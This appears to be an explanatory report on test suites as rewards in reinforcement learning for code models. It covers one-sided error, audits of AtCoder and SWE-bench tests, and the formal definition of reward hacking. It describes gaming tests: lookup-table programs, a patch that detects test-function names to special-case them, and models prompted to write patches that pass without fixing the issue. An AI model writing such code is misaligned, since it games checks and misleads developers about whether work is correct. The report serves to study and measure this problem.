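# Incomplete test suites as rewards that err only by accepting wrong programs

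## What does it mean for a test suite to err only by accepting wrong programs?

A test suite is a finite list of checks that a computer runs on a program to find out whether the program does what it should. Programmers have long used test suites to catch mistakes, and developers of large language models also use them for training. The model writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes the tests. The reward is a proxy for correctness, which no general procedure can compute. Every correct program passes a well-made suite, but some wrong programs pass too, so the reward can be too high but never too low.

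### Programs, tests and rewards

The specification of a program is everything the program should do. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, treat it as an abstract and perfect standard, separate from any written requirements, because a requirements document can contain mistakes. Suppose a user asks a model for a function that takes a year and returns true if it is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, and false otherwise. The specification is the calendar's rule that a year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. If the user had meant the Julian calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year, a different function would be correct.

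A test pairs an input with the output that the specification requires. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, divide a test into a prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the function, and an oracle, which encodes the expected behaviour. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, the prefix supplies the numbers and the oracle checks the returned value. The suite for the leap-year function has three tests, with expected outputs of false for 2023 and true for 2024 and 2000.

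A language model can write different programs in response to the same request, or prompt. Its policy is the probability distribution over the programs it may write for each prompt. For example, a policy might answer the leap-year prompt with one of four programs. The probabilities in this example are arbitrary, and the calculations based on them are illustrations worked out for this report, not results from the literature.

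| Program | Returns true for | 2023 | 2024 | 2000 | Passes the suite | Correct | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | leap years by the full rule | false | true | true | yes | yes | 0.30 |
| B | every year divisible by 4 | false | true | true | yes | no (wrong on 1900) | 0.15 |
| C | 2000 and 2024 only | false | true | true | yes | no (wrong on 2020) | 0.05 |
| D | every year | true | true | true | no | no | 0.50 |

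Each program has a true reward c, which is 1 if the program is correct for the prompt and 0 if not, and a test reward R, which is 1 if the program passes every test in the suite and 0 if not. The policy's pass rate p, also written J_R in the literature, is its expected test reward. Its correctness J_c is its expected true reward. Programs A, B and C pass, so p = 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50. Only A is correct, so J_c = 0.30, and a developer who looks only at the pass rate would overestimate how often the model succeeds.

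In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program, such as a test suite, computes the reward. The model writes several programs for a prompt, the tests run on each, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the programs with higher rewards more probable. In one widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, each program's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains code models this way. If the leap-year policy writes 20 programs in exactly its own proportions, the group holds six copies of A, three of B, one of C and ten of D. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every A, B and C scores (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and every D scores −1. The update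 makes D less probable and the programs that pass more probable, and a copy of B, despite its bug about 1900, gets the same score as a copy of A.

### Four groups of programs

Every program falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is correct and whether it passes. G contains the correct programs that pass (here A), H the wrong programs that pass (B and C), N the wrong programs that fail (D), and F the correct programs that fail. In the leap-year example, F is empty. The policy's probabilities of producing a program from each group are p_G, p_H, p_N and p_F.

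Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use the letters G, H and N for the same sets and assume that F is empty, which they write as c ≤ R for every prompt and response. They do this to study accepted errors in isolation, and do not claim that it is true of the checks developers actually use. They call every member of H a "hack", though the definition does not require the cunning that the word suggests. Program B is an ordinary slip that a hurried programmer could make, while C looks like an attempt to get round the tests, but both belong to H because they are wrong and pass. "Accepted error" is a more neutral name.

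The sizes of the groups determine how far the pass rate strays from correctness. For any single program, R equals c, plus 1 if the program is in H, minus 1 if it is in F. Averaging over the programs that the policy writes gives

p = J_c + p_H − p_F.

When F is empty the last term vanishes, and what remains is the identity on which most of the later argument depends:

p − J_c = p_H.

In the example, the combined probability of B and C is p_H = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The accepted-error share, which is the share of passing programs that are wrong, is q = p_H / p = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4. The probability of a correct program is then p(1 − q) = 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30. Together, p and q describe the situation completely, but the tests measure only p.

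One-sided error means that F is empty. This is a condition on every program, so it is stronger than a statement about averages. If F were not empty, the pass rate could equal correctness because accepted wrong programs and rejected correct programs cancelled out, or it could fall below correctness. Suppose the suite's author forgets the rule about centuries and replaces the test on 2000 with one that expects true for 1900. Program A returns false for 1900 and fails. C fails too, D still fails on 2023, and only B passes. The pass rate is now 0.15 while correctness is still 0.30, and by the identity the difference is p_H − p_F = 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15. Training on this suite would steer the policy towards B, which shares the author's mistake.

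The identity also depends on the all-or-nothing reward, which Xu and colleagues give as the standard reward in reinforcement learning for code: 1 if the program produces the expected output on every test, 0 otherwise. If the reward were instead the fraction of tests passed, a correct program would still receive 1, so the reward would still never fall below c. But D, which is right on two of the three tests, would receive 2/3, and the average reward of the leap-year policy would rise to 0.50 + 0.50 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. The gap between average reward and correctness would be about 0.53, with 0.20 from accepted errors and 0.33 from D, which the all-or-nothing reward rejects.

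With more than one prompt, p, J_c and p_H are averages over the prompts, and the identity still holds. The share q is the averaged p_H divided by the averaged p, which is not the same as the average of the shares on the separate prompts. For example, a policy might pass on one prompt 90% of the time, always with correct programs, and on an equally frequent prompt 10% of the time, always with wrong ones. The average of the two shares is 0.5, but across both prompts p = 0.50 and p_H = 0.05, so q = 0.1. Because q weights each prompt by how often the policy passes on it, q can be low even when every passing program on some prompt is wrong, as long as the policy seldom passes on that prompt.

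### Why the error runs in this direction

A test is valid if every correct program passes it. The three leap-year tests, for 2023, 2024 and 2000, are valid because their expected outputs follow from the calendar's rule, and a correct program gives the right output for every year. Passing a valid test is therefore necessary for correctness but not sufficient, since a program can be right on those three years and wrong on 1900.

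Staats and colleagues define a test oracle as the rule that determines whether a given program passes a given test. They call an oracle complete if it passes every program that behaves correctly on the test's input. A program that is correct with respect to its specification behaves correctly on every test input. With a complete oracle, a correct program therefore passes every test, so R = 1 whenever c = 1.

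A program that passes the suite can still be wrong, for two reasons. It can behave correctly on every input in the suite and wrongly on an input outside it, as B does. The oracle can also pass a program that misbehaves on an input in the suite. For example, if a test for a sorting function checks only whether the output is in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. Staats and colleagues regard such weak oracles as the usual case in practice, since an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs and so miss faults in the rest. Whether an incomplete suite lacks inputs or lacks checks on the inputs it has, the defect puts programs into H and none into F.

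Longer suites do not remove H when the set of possible inputs is unbounded. For any finite list of inputs and expected outputs, we can write a program that returns the stored output for each listed input and some fixed value for every other input. This lookup table passes every test. It is also wrong for at least one choice of the fixed value, because two different values cannot both be right on an untested input with a single right answer. Program C is such a table, with "false" as its fixed value. If we add 2020 to the suite, C fails, but the same table with a row for 2020 passes.

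The argument shows that the suite always accepts some wrong program, but not how likely the policy is to write it. The gap between the pass rate and correctness is p_H, which depends on both the policy and the suite. A lookup table that the model never writes adds nothing to p_H. In the leap-year example, the honest-looking mistake B contributes three times as much to p_H as the table C does.

A function with finitely many inputs is the exception. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove such a function correct by trying every input, and can narrow an unbounded claim until it becomes finite, for instance to dates within 10,000 years of today. Few specifications are that small, but if the leap-year specification covered only the years 1 to 9999, a suite with all 9,999 years would leave both H and F empty, and R would equal c.

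### Origins in software testing

Exhaustive testing can be infeasible even when the number of possible inputs is finite. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 million billion, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra famously concluded that tests can show that a program has bugs but can never show that it has none.

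In the notation above, a failed valid test proves c = 0, but a pass proves nothing about c. Dijkstra's conclusion holds as long as the tester treats the program as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs, a condition that people who quote him tend to drop. His remedy was to use the program's internal structure to show that if certain cases work, all the others must. A test suite used as a reward only compares outputs, so a program that implements the general rule earns the same reward as one that lists the expected answers.

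Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) gave a more hopeful answer. Their theorem in *Toward a theory of test data selection* states that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. It depends on two properties of the criterion used to choose sets of test inputs. An example of a criterion is "three years, at least one of them divisible by 100". Bougé (1985) restates the two properties in logical form in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*. A criterion is reliable for a program if the program either passes every test set that satisfies the criterion or fails every one. A criterion is valid if, whenever the program errs on some input, the program fails at least one test set that satisfies the criterion.

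The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a criterion is both reliable and valid, and a program passes one test set that satisfies it but still errs on some input. Because the criterion is valid, the program fails another test set that also satisfies it. Because the criterion is reliable, the program must then fail the original set too, which contradicts the assumption that it passed. So a program that passes one such test set has no errors.

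Under the criterion just quoted, program B passes the set 2023, 2024, 2000 and fails the set 2023, 2024, 1900, so the criterion is valid but not reliable for B. The criterion "three years between 2001 and 2099" is reliable but not valid for B, which passes every possible set because dividing by 4 gives the right answer throughout that range. To get both properties for B, a tester can require every set to include a year such as 1900, which is divisible by 100 but not by 400. This criterion is not reliable for program C, which passes 1900, 2023, 2024 and fails 1900, 2020, 2023. A criterion that is both reliable and valid for one wrong program can therefore be unreliable for another, and a tester who could pick the right one for the program at hand would already know a good deal about its mistakes.

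Goodenough and Gerhart acknowledge that their theorem is useful in practice only if a test can be shown to be reliable, and that testing all the statements, predicates or paths of a program is usually not enough. Reliability is harder to achieve when a suite is used as a reward, because the same suite has to work for every program the policy may write. Bougé describes a related idea from mutation testing, in which the tester considers a whole neighbourhood of programs that the one under test might be. When a policy writes the program, that neighbourhood includes lookup tables.

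Bougé also noticed the asymmetry described at the start of this section. Goodenough and Gerhart's formalism deals mainly with tests that succeed, because any failure immediately shows that the program is incorrect. A correct program passes all the tests they consider. Bougé suggested reading Dijkstra's sentence in light of this asymmetry, which he thought was a general feature of testing.

A later framework by Gourlay, on which Staats and colleagues build, turns the same asymmetry into a requirement that the oracle return true on every test of a correct program. Staats and colleagues object that this requirement is far too weak, since an oracle that returns true for every program also meets it. With such an oracle, the leap-year policy has a pass rate of 1, its correctness stays at 0.30, and p_H is 0.70. A reward can therefore err in only one direction and still carry no information. How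 informative a one-sided suite is depends on the size of H, which the requirement does not limit.

### Words that change sides

The literature on test oracles has names for both directions of error. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 work by William Howden. It defines soundness and completeness by comparing an oracle with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. Staats and colleagues use the words the same way, but other authors do not, and several common terms have nearly opposite meanings in different fields.

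| Term | Where it concerns wrong programs that pass | Where it concerns correct programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| sound | Staats and colleagues; Barr and colleagues: a sound oracle accepts nothing wrong | Xu and colleagues: a sound test is one that the reference solution passes |
| complete | everyday speech: a complete suite leaves no fault uncaught | Staats and colleagues; Barr and colleagues: a complete oracle accepts everything right |
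| valid | Goodenough and Gerhart: a valid criterion can expose every error | Chu and colleagues: an invalid assertion in a generated test can fail correct code |
| false positive | RLVR, where a pass is the positive result: a wrong program that passes | bug-finding, where a reported bug is the positive result: a correct program that fails |

The conflicting uses of "sound" are the easiest to misread. Xu and colleagues train a model to write tests, and their "soundness error" is the probability that the known good solution fails a generated test. Barr and colleagues would call this a failure of completeness. Bougé says Goodenough and Gerhart's tests lack bias because a correct program passes them all, and he describes this lack of bias as a kind of soundness. A reader who applies one work's definition to another can get the direction of the error backwards.

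An "accepted error" is a program in H, and a "wrongly rejected program" is one in F. Neither term has a competing meaning. "Valid test" is used here only as defined above, for a test that every correct program passes. "Incomplete" has its everyday meaning, that the suite lacks some check that would expose a wrong program. In the software-testing literature, however, the oracle of an incomplete suite of valid tests is called complete and unsound.

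## Do real test suites err only in that direction?

Auditors of test suites nearly always find wrong programs that the tests accept. They also find correct programs that the tests reject, and how many depends on where the tests came from. Contest organisers write tests to judge any program a stranger may submit, and their suites err almost only by accepting wrong programs. Many tasks for coding agents (language models that edit files and run commands in a software project) instead reuse tests that the project's maintainers wrote for one change. Those tests often reject programs that make the same change correctly in another way.

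Published rates are easy to misread because audits count different things. For accepted errors, some audits report the share of tasks whose tests accept at least one wrong program, and others report the share of passing programs that are wrong. Only the second estimates q, the accepted-error share, and only for the people or models that wrote those programs. For wrong rejections, most audits count the tasks whose tests reject some correct program, but p_F also depends on how often the policy writes such programs.

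### Contest problems

AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs each submitted program on a hidden test suite and accepts it if it passes. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, looked for wrong programs among the accepted ones. For each of 106 problems, a coding agent received the problem statement and one human solution and wrote up to 50 inputs meant to break wrong programs. The agent saw neither AtCoder's tests nor the programs being checked. The researchers ran the inputs on 20,375 accepted C++ programs, taking the first 200 for each problem, or all of them if there were fewer. A program counted as wrong only if its output differed from the output that eight accepted solutions agreed on. A validator that a model wrote from the problem statement alone also had to confirm that the input obeyed the problem's rules.

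With OpenAI's Codex as the agent, the audit found 589 wrong programs, 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. Four other agents found 317 more, bringing the total to 906, or 4.4%. Human reviewers checked 203 of the findings and overturned none. Both totals are minimums, since a program still counts as correct if no agent's inputs triggered its bug.

The 589 wrongly accepted programs belong to 74 of the 106 problems. So the tests for 70% of the problems accept at least one wrong program that a contestant submitted, although the same audit found only 2.9% of the accepted programs to be wrong. The 70% would rise with more submissions per problem, even if the tests stayed the same.

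Xie and colleagues do not extend their rate to all of AtCoder. Their sample covers 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for these problems, and they left out problems with several right answers. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught 1,136 that Codex's tests missed, so the findings do not show that AtCoder's suites are worse than Codex's.

Hidden suites are usually private, so training sets often need tests of their own. CodeContests, the dataset released with the contest-programming model AlphaCode in 2022, used tests made by mutation. To compare ways of writing tests, Xie and colleagues collected 1,964 attempts by language models at 41 recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site, which publishes only a few sample tests for each problem. Of these, 596 passed the samples, and at least 63 of those were wrong, so q is at least 10.6% for a reward that uses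 only the samples. CodeContests+, an improved version of the CodeContests method, caught 81% of the 63 wrong programs with 50 inputs per problem, and a coding agent's tests caught 95%.

The share of wrong programs also depends on the task. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), models repair programs that contain planted bugs, and a repair counts as successful if it passes tests inherited from older benchmarks. Experts with more than five years of Python experience read 100 repairs that had passed and found none of them wrong. LeetCode, a practice site with its own hidden tests, was also used to check 216 repairs that had passed the inherited tests but differed from the reference program, and it rejected 4 (1.85%). These samples are small. By this report's calculation, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be up to about 3% in the first check and between 0.7% and 4.7% in the second. LeetCode's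 tests are incomplete too, so some of the 212 repairs it accepted may also be wrong.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 for writing code from scratch on LiveCodeBench, one of its source benchmarks. The suggested explanation for the difference is that a repair starts from a nearly correct program, so there are fewer errors for a weak suite to miss. Consistent with this, the 4 repairs that LeetCode rejected contained more unnecessary rewriting on average than the others. If the explanation is right, a suite that looks reliable when models repair code can accept more errors when they write it from scratch.

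### Repository tasks that accept wrong patches

SWE-bench, a widely used source of repository tasks, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model the text of an issue, such as a bug report, and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that came with the human fix (the gold patch) and does not break the older tests. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these tasks that engineers had reviewed.

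Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified by targeting code that the existing tests did not reach and by writing plausible wrong patches to see which ones passed. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new ones, which dropped the leading agent to fifth place. However, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team found that some of its added tests, in 53 of the 500 tasks, checked for behaviour particular to the gold patch. The team revised or removed these before counting. If it missed others, the 2,184 include some correct patches.

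Counting tasks gives different numbers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch. That figure comes from the first version of Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), which covered only 49 of the 500 tasks, all from Astropy and Django. Rajan has since lowered the rate.

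Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches for each task that passed the tests without solving the issue. The model saw the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. At first, 14 of the 49 tasks (28.6%) seemed to accept such a patch, but on three of them the only passing patches were the gold patch itself or a trivial rewording of it. For the rest, another model wrote scripts that ran the patched code on 6 to 12 inputs and compared the results with those of the gold patch. Eleven tasks (22.4%) accepted a patch that behaved differently.

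A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, broke 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. It broke 35 tasks, or 71%, in at least one run. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites another group's finding that 77% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept at least one incorrect patch. The lookup-table argument implies that a good enough attacker would break nearly every task, so the higher rate with a stronger attacker is expected. Rajan therefore recommends naming the attacker whenever publishing such a rate.

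A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch is not always wrong, since the issue may leave some behaviour open. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. But some of the attacks are plainly wrong. One Astropy patch looks for the names of two test functions among the functions currently running and changes its behaviour only for them. When Rajan attacked the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, one passing patch that was supposed to rewrite database queries was instead a table of the 16 queries in the tests, like program C in the leap-year example.

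Attack rates show what a suite allows, but a policy that hasn't been told to cheat may seldom exploit these weaknesses. Rajan therefore also examined patches that had already been used as training data. One set came from SWE-smith, a collection of repository tasks with planted bugs. It contains 5,016 recorded attempts that passed their tests and were used to train a model. Rajan ran 873 patches from this set that differed from the reference fixes and compared the behaviour of each with its reference. A model that reviewed the differences judged 60 of the patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. A second model agreed on 56 of these and added others, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. The same method gave 5.4% for R2E-Gym and 2.3% for Open-SWE-Traces, two other public training sets. No human checked the verdicts on these training patches.

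These shares are well below the 19.78% from SWE-ABS, but the patches come from different models and tasks, and the auditors disagreed about what makes a patch wrong. On DeepSWE, another benchmark, Rajan found that only 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. Rajan's rule for calling a patch wrong required a difference in behaviour on a stated requirement, followed by three verdicts from models. TestJack, a tool that writes new tests for requirements a patch may violate, rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined. The two audits also covered different models and attempts, so their rates do not measure exactly the same thing, but a gap this wide leaves q for repository tasks very uncertain.

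### Tests that reject correct patches

The audits so far concern H, the wrong programs that pass, and not F, the correct programs that fail. For repository tasks, F is often nonempty.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious defects in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. Only the second column of the table comes from OpenAI, and the other figures are this report's own calculations.

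| Defect | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of the code that the task does not require | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for behaviour that the task does not describe | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other defects | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to audit, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct patches make a model fail, so they are more common in this sample than in the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no defects, the rate for all 500 would be 82/500, or 16.4%. Without the seven tasks in the "other" row, whose defects OpenAI does not describe, it would be 15%.

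The true rate is probably higher. If o3 solves a task every time, the tests accept the kind of patch o3 writes but may still reject a different correct one. OpenAI's engineers had also already tried to remove unfair tests from these tasks in 2024. That review flagged 61.1% of 1,699 original SWE-bench tasks, according to *RoboBugBench*.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) covers a whole training set instead of selecting tasks by failure. Two language models inspected the tests of 2,265 SWE-Gym tasks and marked every check that might reject a correct patch. For each marked check, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the task statement but differed from the gold patch in the detail in question. A task counted as defective only if its tests rejected such a patch, which happened on 1,091 tasks (48%). Both models confirmed the defect on 963 of these (43% of all tasks).

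The agents deliberately wrote these patches to differ from the gold patch, much as Rajan's attacker deliberately wrote wrong patches. So the 48% is a share of tasks and does not show what fraction of the correct patches a model normally writes would fail the tests. OpenAI's audit is more closely tied to p_F because its sample started from tasks that a model had failed, but it does not measure p_F either.

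OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit in July 2026, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents then examined these tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Panels of five engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

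"Broken" here covers errors in both directions. OpenAI lists four main defects: overly strict tests, prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce, misleading prompts, and tests that cover too little of the requested feature. Low coverage lets incomplete patches pass, so it adds to H. It was the engineers' most common choice of main problem on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents' on 4.1%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, so roughly a quarter of the benchmark has defects that mostly cause the tests to reject reasonable patches.

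If a prompt is misleading, a patch that follows it is correct when the specification is what the prompt asks for, but wrong when the specification is what the project's maintainers wanted. The tests wrongly reject the patch only in the first case. OpenAI's reviewers looked for requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer from the prompt and the surrounding code, and most of the examples OpenAI gives do not depend on which specification is used.

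### Why a correct program fails

The simplest cause of wrong rejection is a wrong expected output, as in the leap-year test that expects true for 1900. Taking the answer from several independent programs reduces the risk but does not remove it. In the AtCoder audit, the expected outputs came from eight accepted solutions, and Codex's inputs at first seemed to expose 729 wrong programs. Xie and colleagues then compared the outputs with those of 80 other accepted programs per problem. In 125 cases, most of the 80 agreed with the supposedly wrong program, and 123 of those cases came from a single problem. A mistake in one test can thus cause almost every correct program for a task to be rejected, even when the rest of the suite works well.

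A test can also be too strict about the form of the answer. Suppose a task asks for an order in which to do three jobs, where jobs 1 and 2 must come before job 3. The orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 are both right, but a test that compares the output with a stored "1, 2, 3" rejects the second. Exact comparison can also reject correct decimal answers, because most programming languages compute 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, which does not match a stored 0.3. Xie and colleagues removed 15 of their 729 findings because of such differences. A checker program avoids both problems by testing whether the answer meets the requirements, within a tolerance for decimal numbers. For a job-ordering task, it would check that each job appears once and after every job it depends on.

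In repository tasks, the tests may refer to a name the task never mentions. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for type hints to appear in the diagrams pylint generates. The gold patch happened to put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. A correct patch without a function of that name fails before any check runs.

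The tests may also require more than the task describes, because maintainers often fix several things at once. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one missing case in a function that finds modular roots. The human fix addressed three separate issues and included tests for all of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

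Time limits can also make tests reject correct programs. If the problem states a limit, a program that exceeds it does not meet the specification, so rejecting it is correct. But if only the test system sets the limit, a correct program can fail because the machine is slow or busy. Xie and colleagues excluded verdicts about time from their count of bugs, arguing that whether a slow program is wrong depends on what the problem's author intended, which nobody can now recover.

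Tests can also reject correct programs by using inputs that the task rules out. For example, a program that orders jobs may assume that no two jobs depend on each other, because the problem guarantees it. A test that breaks this guarantee may crash a correct program. Across all five agents in the AtCoder audit, 1,094 accepted programs failed only on inputs that the validators judged illegal. Without the validators, the audit would have counted all of them as wrong.

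Finally, tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the program. A test that contacts a website fails when the network is down, and a test that depends on timing or random numbers may pass on one run and fail on the next. The all-or-nothing reward makes this worse. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.1% chance of failing by accident, a correct program fails the suite with probability 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

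Some failures of this kind happen on every run. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) tested 50 gold patches with its own system for running SWE-bench tests, and 23 failed. For nine tasks, the system used a standard Python test runner on projects that have their own. For seven, the runner's test names no longer matched those on record. The benchmark's official system was not at fault in the nine cases, but anyone who builds a training environment has to solve the same problems. Running the gold patch first is an easy way to catch such faults, but it does not catch narrow tests, which the gold patch passes by construction.

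### Where the one-sided picture is a good approximation

Treating F as empty is reasonable for contest problems with trusted expected outputs and a proper answer checker. The problem statement fixes the input format, the output and usually the time limit, and no test depends on the name of an internal function. AtCoder's own suites fit this description, at least for problems with a single right answer. On all 74 problems where Codex found accepted errors, the validators approved every official test input. About 200 people per problem had also written programs that passed, which would be unlikely if a test had a wrong expected output. This evidence is indirect, because the audit did not look for correct programs that AtCoder had rejected. It also covers only the official suites, and tests generated later for a training set can contain illegal inputs or wrong outputs.

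For repository tasks with inherited tests, the approximation fails, and the error can be large. As an invented example, suppose that a policy solves a task like the one from pylint 60% of the time, but only one in six of its correct patches uses the function name that the tests import, and another 5% of its patches are wrong but accepted. Then p_G = 0.10, p_F = 0.50 and p_H = 0.05. The pass rate is 0.15 and p(1 − q) is 0.10, while correctness is 0.60. In general, p(1 − q) equals p_G, the probability that a patch is both correct and accepted, so it is lower than J_c by p_F. The accepted-error share q is still the fraction of passing programs that are wrong, but J_c can no longer be calculated from p and q alone.

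If every patch in a group fails the tests for such a task, they all get the same reward, and Group Relative Policy Optimization does not favour any of them. If some pass, the update favours patches that resemble the gold patch, including in details that do not matter to the user. A model can also pass such tests by remembering the original project. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task did not ask for. While working on the task, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in Django 4.1.

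Both kinds of error can occur in the same training set. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports that nearly a third of the training tasks that passed an initial screening still gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch, and that when an issue was vague, a model could be penalised for missing requirements it had no way to know. Adding tests helps only with the wrong patches that pass.

Developers can restore one-sided error by changing the task instead of the tests. The SWE-Gym auditors repaired nearly all of their defective tasks by adding requirements to the prompt that state what the tests require without giving away the solution. Once the prompt names the function that the tests import, a patch without that function no longer meets the specification. Such patches move from F to N, the wrong programs that fail, while the test reward of every patch stays the same. The model then has to satisfy requirements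 that the original user may not have cared about, but the prompt at least states them.

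## Does the formal definition of reward hacking count such a suite as hackable?

Under the formal definition of reward hacking, whether an incomplete suite of valid tests is hackable depends on which policies we compare. The suite is unhackable if there is one prompt and each policy has a single program it always writes, but hackable if policies can write several programs with different probabilities, as language models do.

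### The definition and two theorems

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They take two reward functions and a set of policies, and compare how each reward ranks the policies. The pair R and c is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_R(π) < J_R(π′) and J_c(π) > J_c(π′).

A change of policy from π to π′ that raises the pass rate and lowers correctness can be called a reversal. A pair of reward functions with no reversal is unhackable.

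Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if the set contains a reversal, whether or not training would produce it. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path training takes, because deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are often highly random. They concede that the definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that hacking is far from guaranteed when a proxy is hackable.

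Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value. A pair is always unhackable if its rewards are equivalent or one of them is trivial, but other unhackable pairs may exist. One candidate is the true reward paired with a coarser version of it. A reward is a simplification of another if it turns some of the other's strict rankings into ties but never reverses a ranking or breaks a tie. The finer reward is called a refinement of the coarser one.

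Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that for at least one policy in the set, every policy with nearly the same probabilities is also in the set. The set of all policies meets this condition. Under the theorem, two non-trivial rewards on such a set are unhackable only if they are equivalent. So if the true reward is non-trivial, any non-trivial proxy that ranks even one pair of policies differently is hackable.

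The proof relies on expected reward being linear. When a task ends after one action, such as writing a program, a policy's expected reward is the sum, over all programs, of each program's probability times its reward. In longer tasks it is a similar sum over visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state. So the policies that share a given expected proxy reward form a flat surface, and the policies that share a given expected true reward form another. If the two surfaces through a policy inside the open set cross there, a small step from that policy can raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward, which is a reversal. For an unhackable pair the two surfaces must therefore coincide. Because each reward's surfaces are parallel, any two policies that tie on one reward then also tie on the other. If the ties agree and nothing reverses, the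 two rewards rank all the policies in the same order.

The result is more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Theorem 2 states that for any reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the original reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. The negative reverses every strict ranking, so the order must change at some point on the path. At the first change, a strict ranking has become a tie but none has reversed, so the reward there is unhackable with respect to the original but not equivalent to it.

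Skalse and colleagues required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends their definition to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. Suppose the set contains only "always write A" and "always write D", where A is the correct leap-year program and D returns true for every year. Any non-trivial reward must prefer one of these policies. A reward that prefers A is equivalent to c, and a reward that prefers D forms a hackable pair with c. Adding mixtures of A and D does not help, because a reward that prefers A to D also prefers mixtures with more of A in them. If the set also includes a policy that always writes B, the program that accepts every year divisible by 4, the visit counts no longer all lie on one line and the corrected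 theorem applies. The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but not that the test reward is one.

### One prompt and one fixed program

The rest of this section applies these definitions to test suites. Derivations without a named source are this report's own. The example uses the leap-year suite and policies that always write the same program.

| Policy | Pass rate J_R | Correctness J_c |
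|---|---|---|
| always A (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| always B (wrong, passes) | 1 | 0 |
| always D (wrong, fails) | 0 | 0 |

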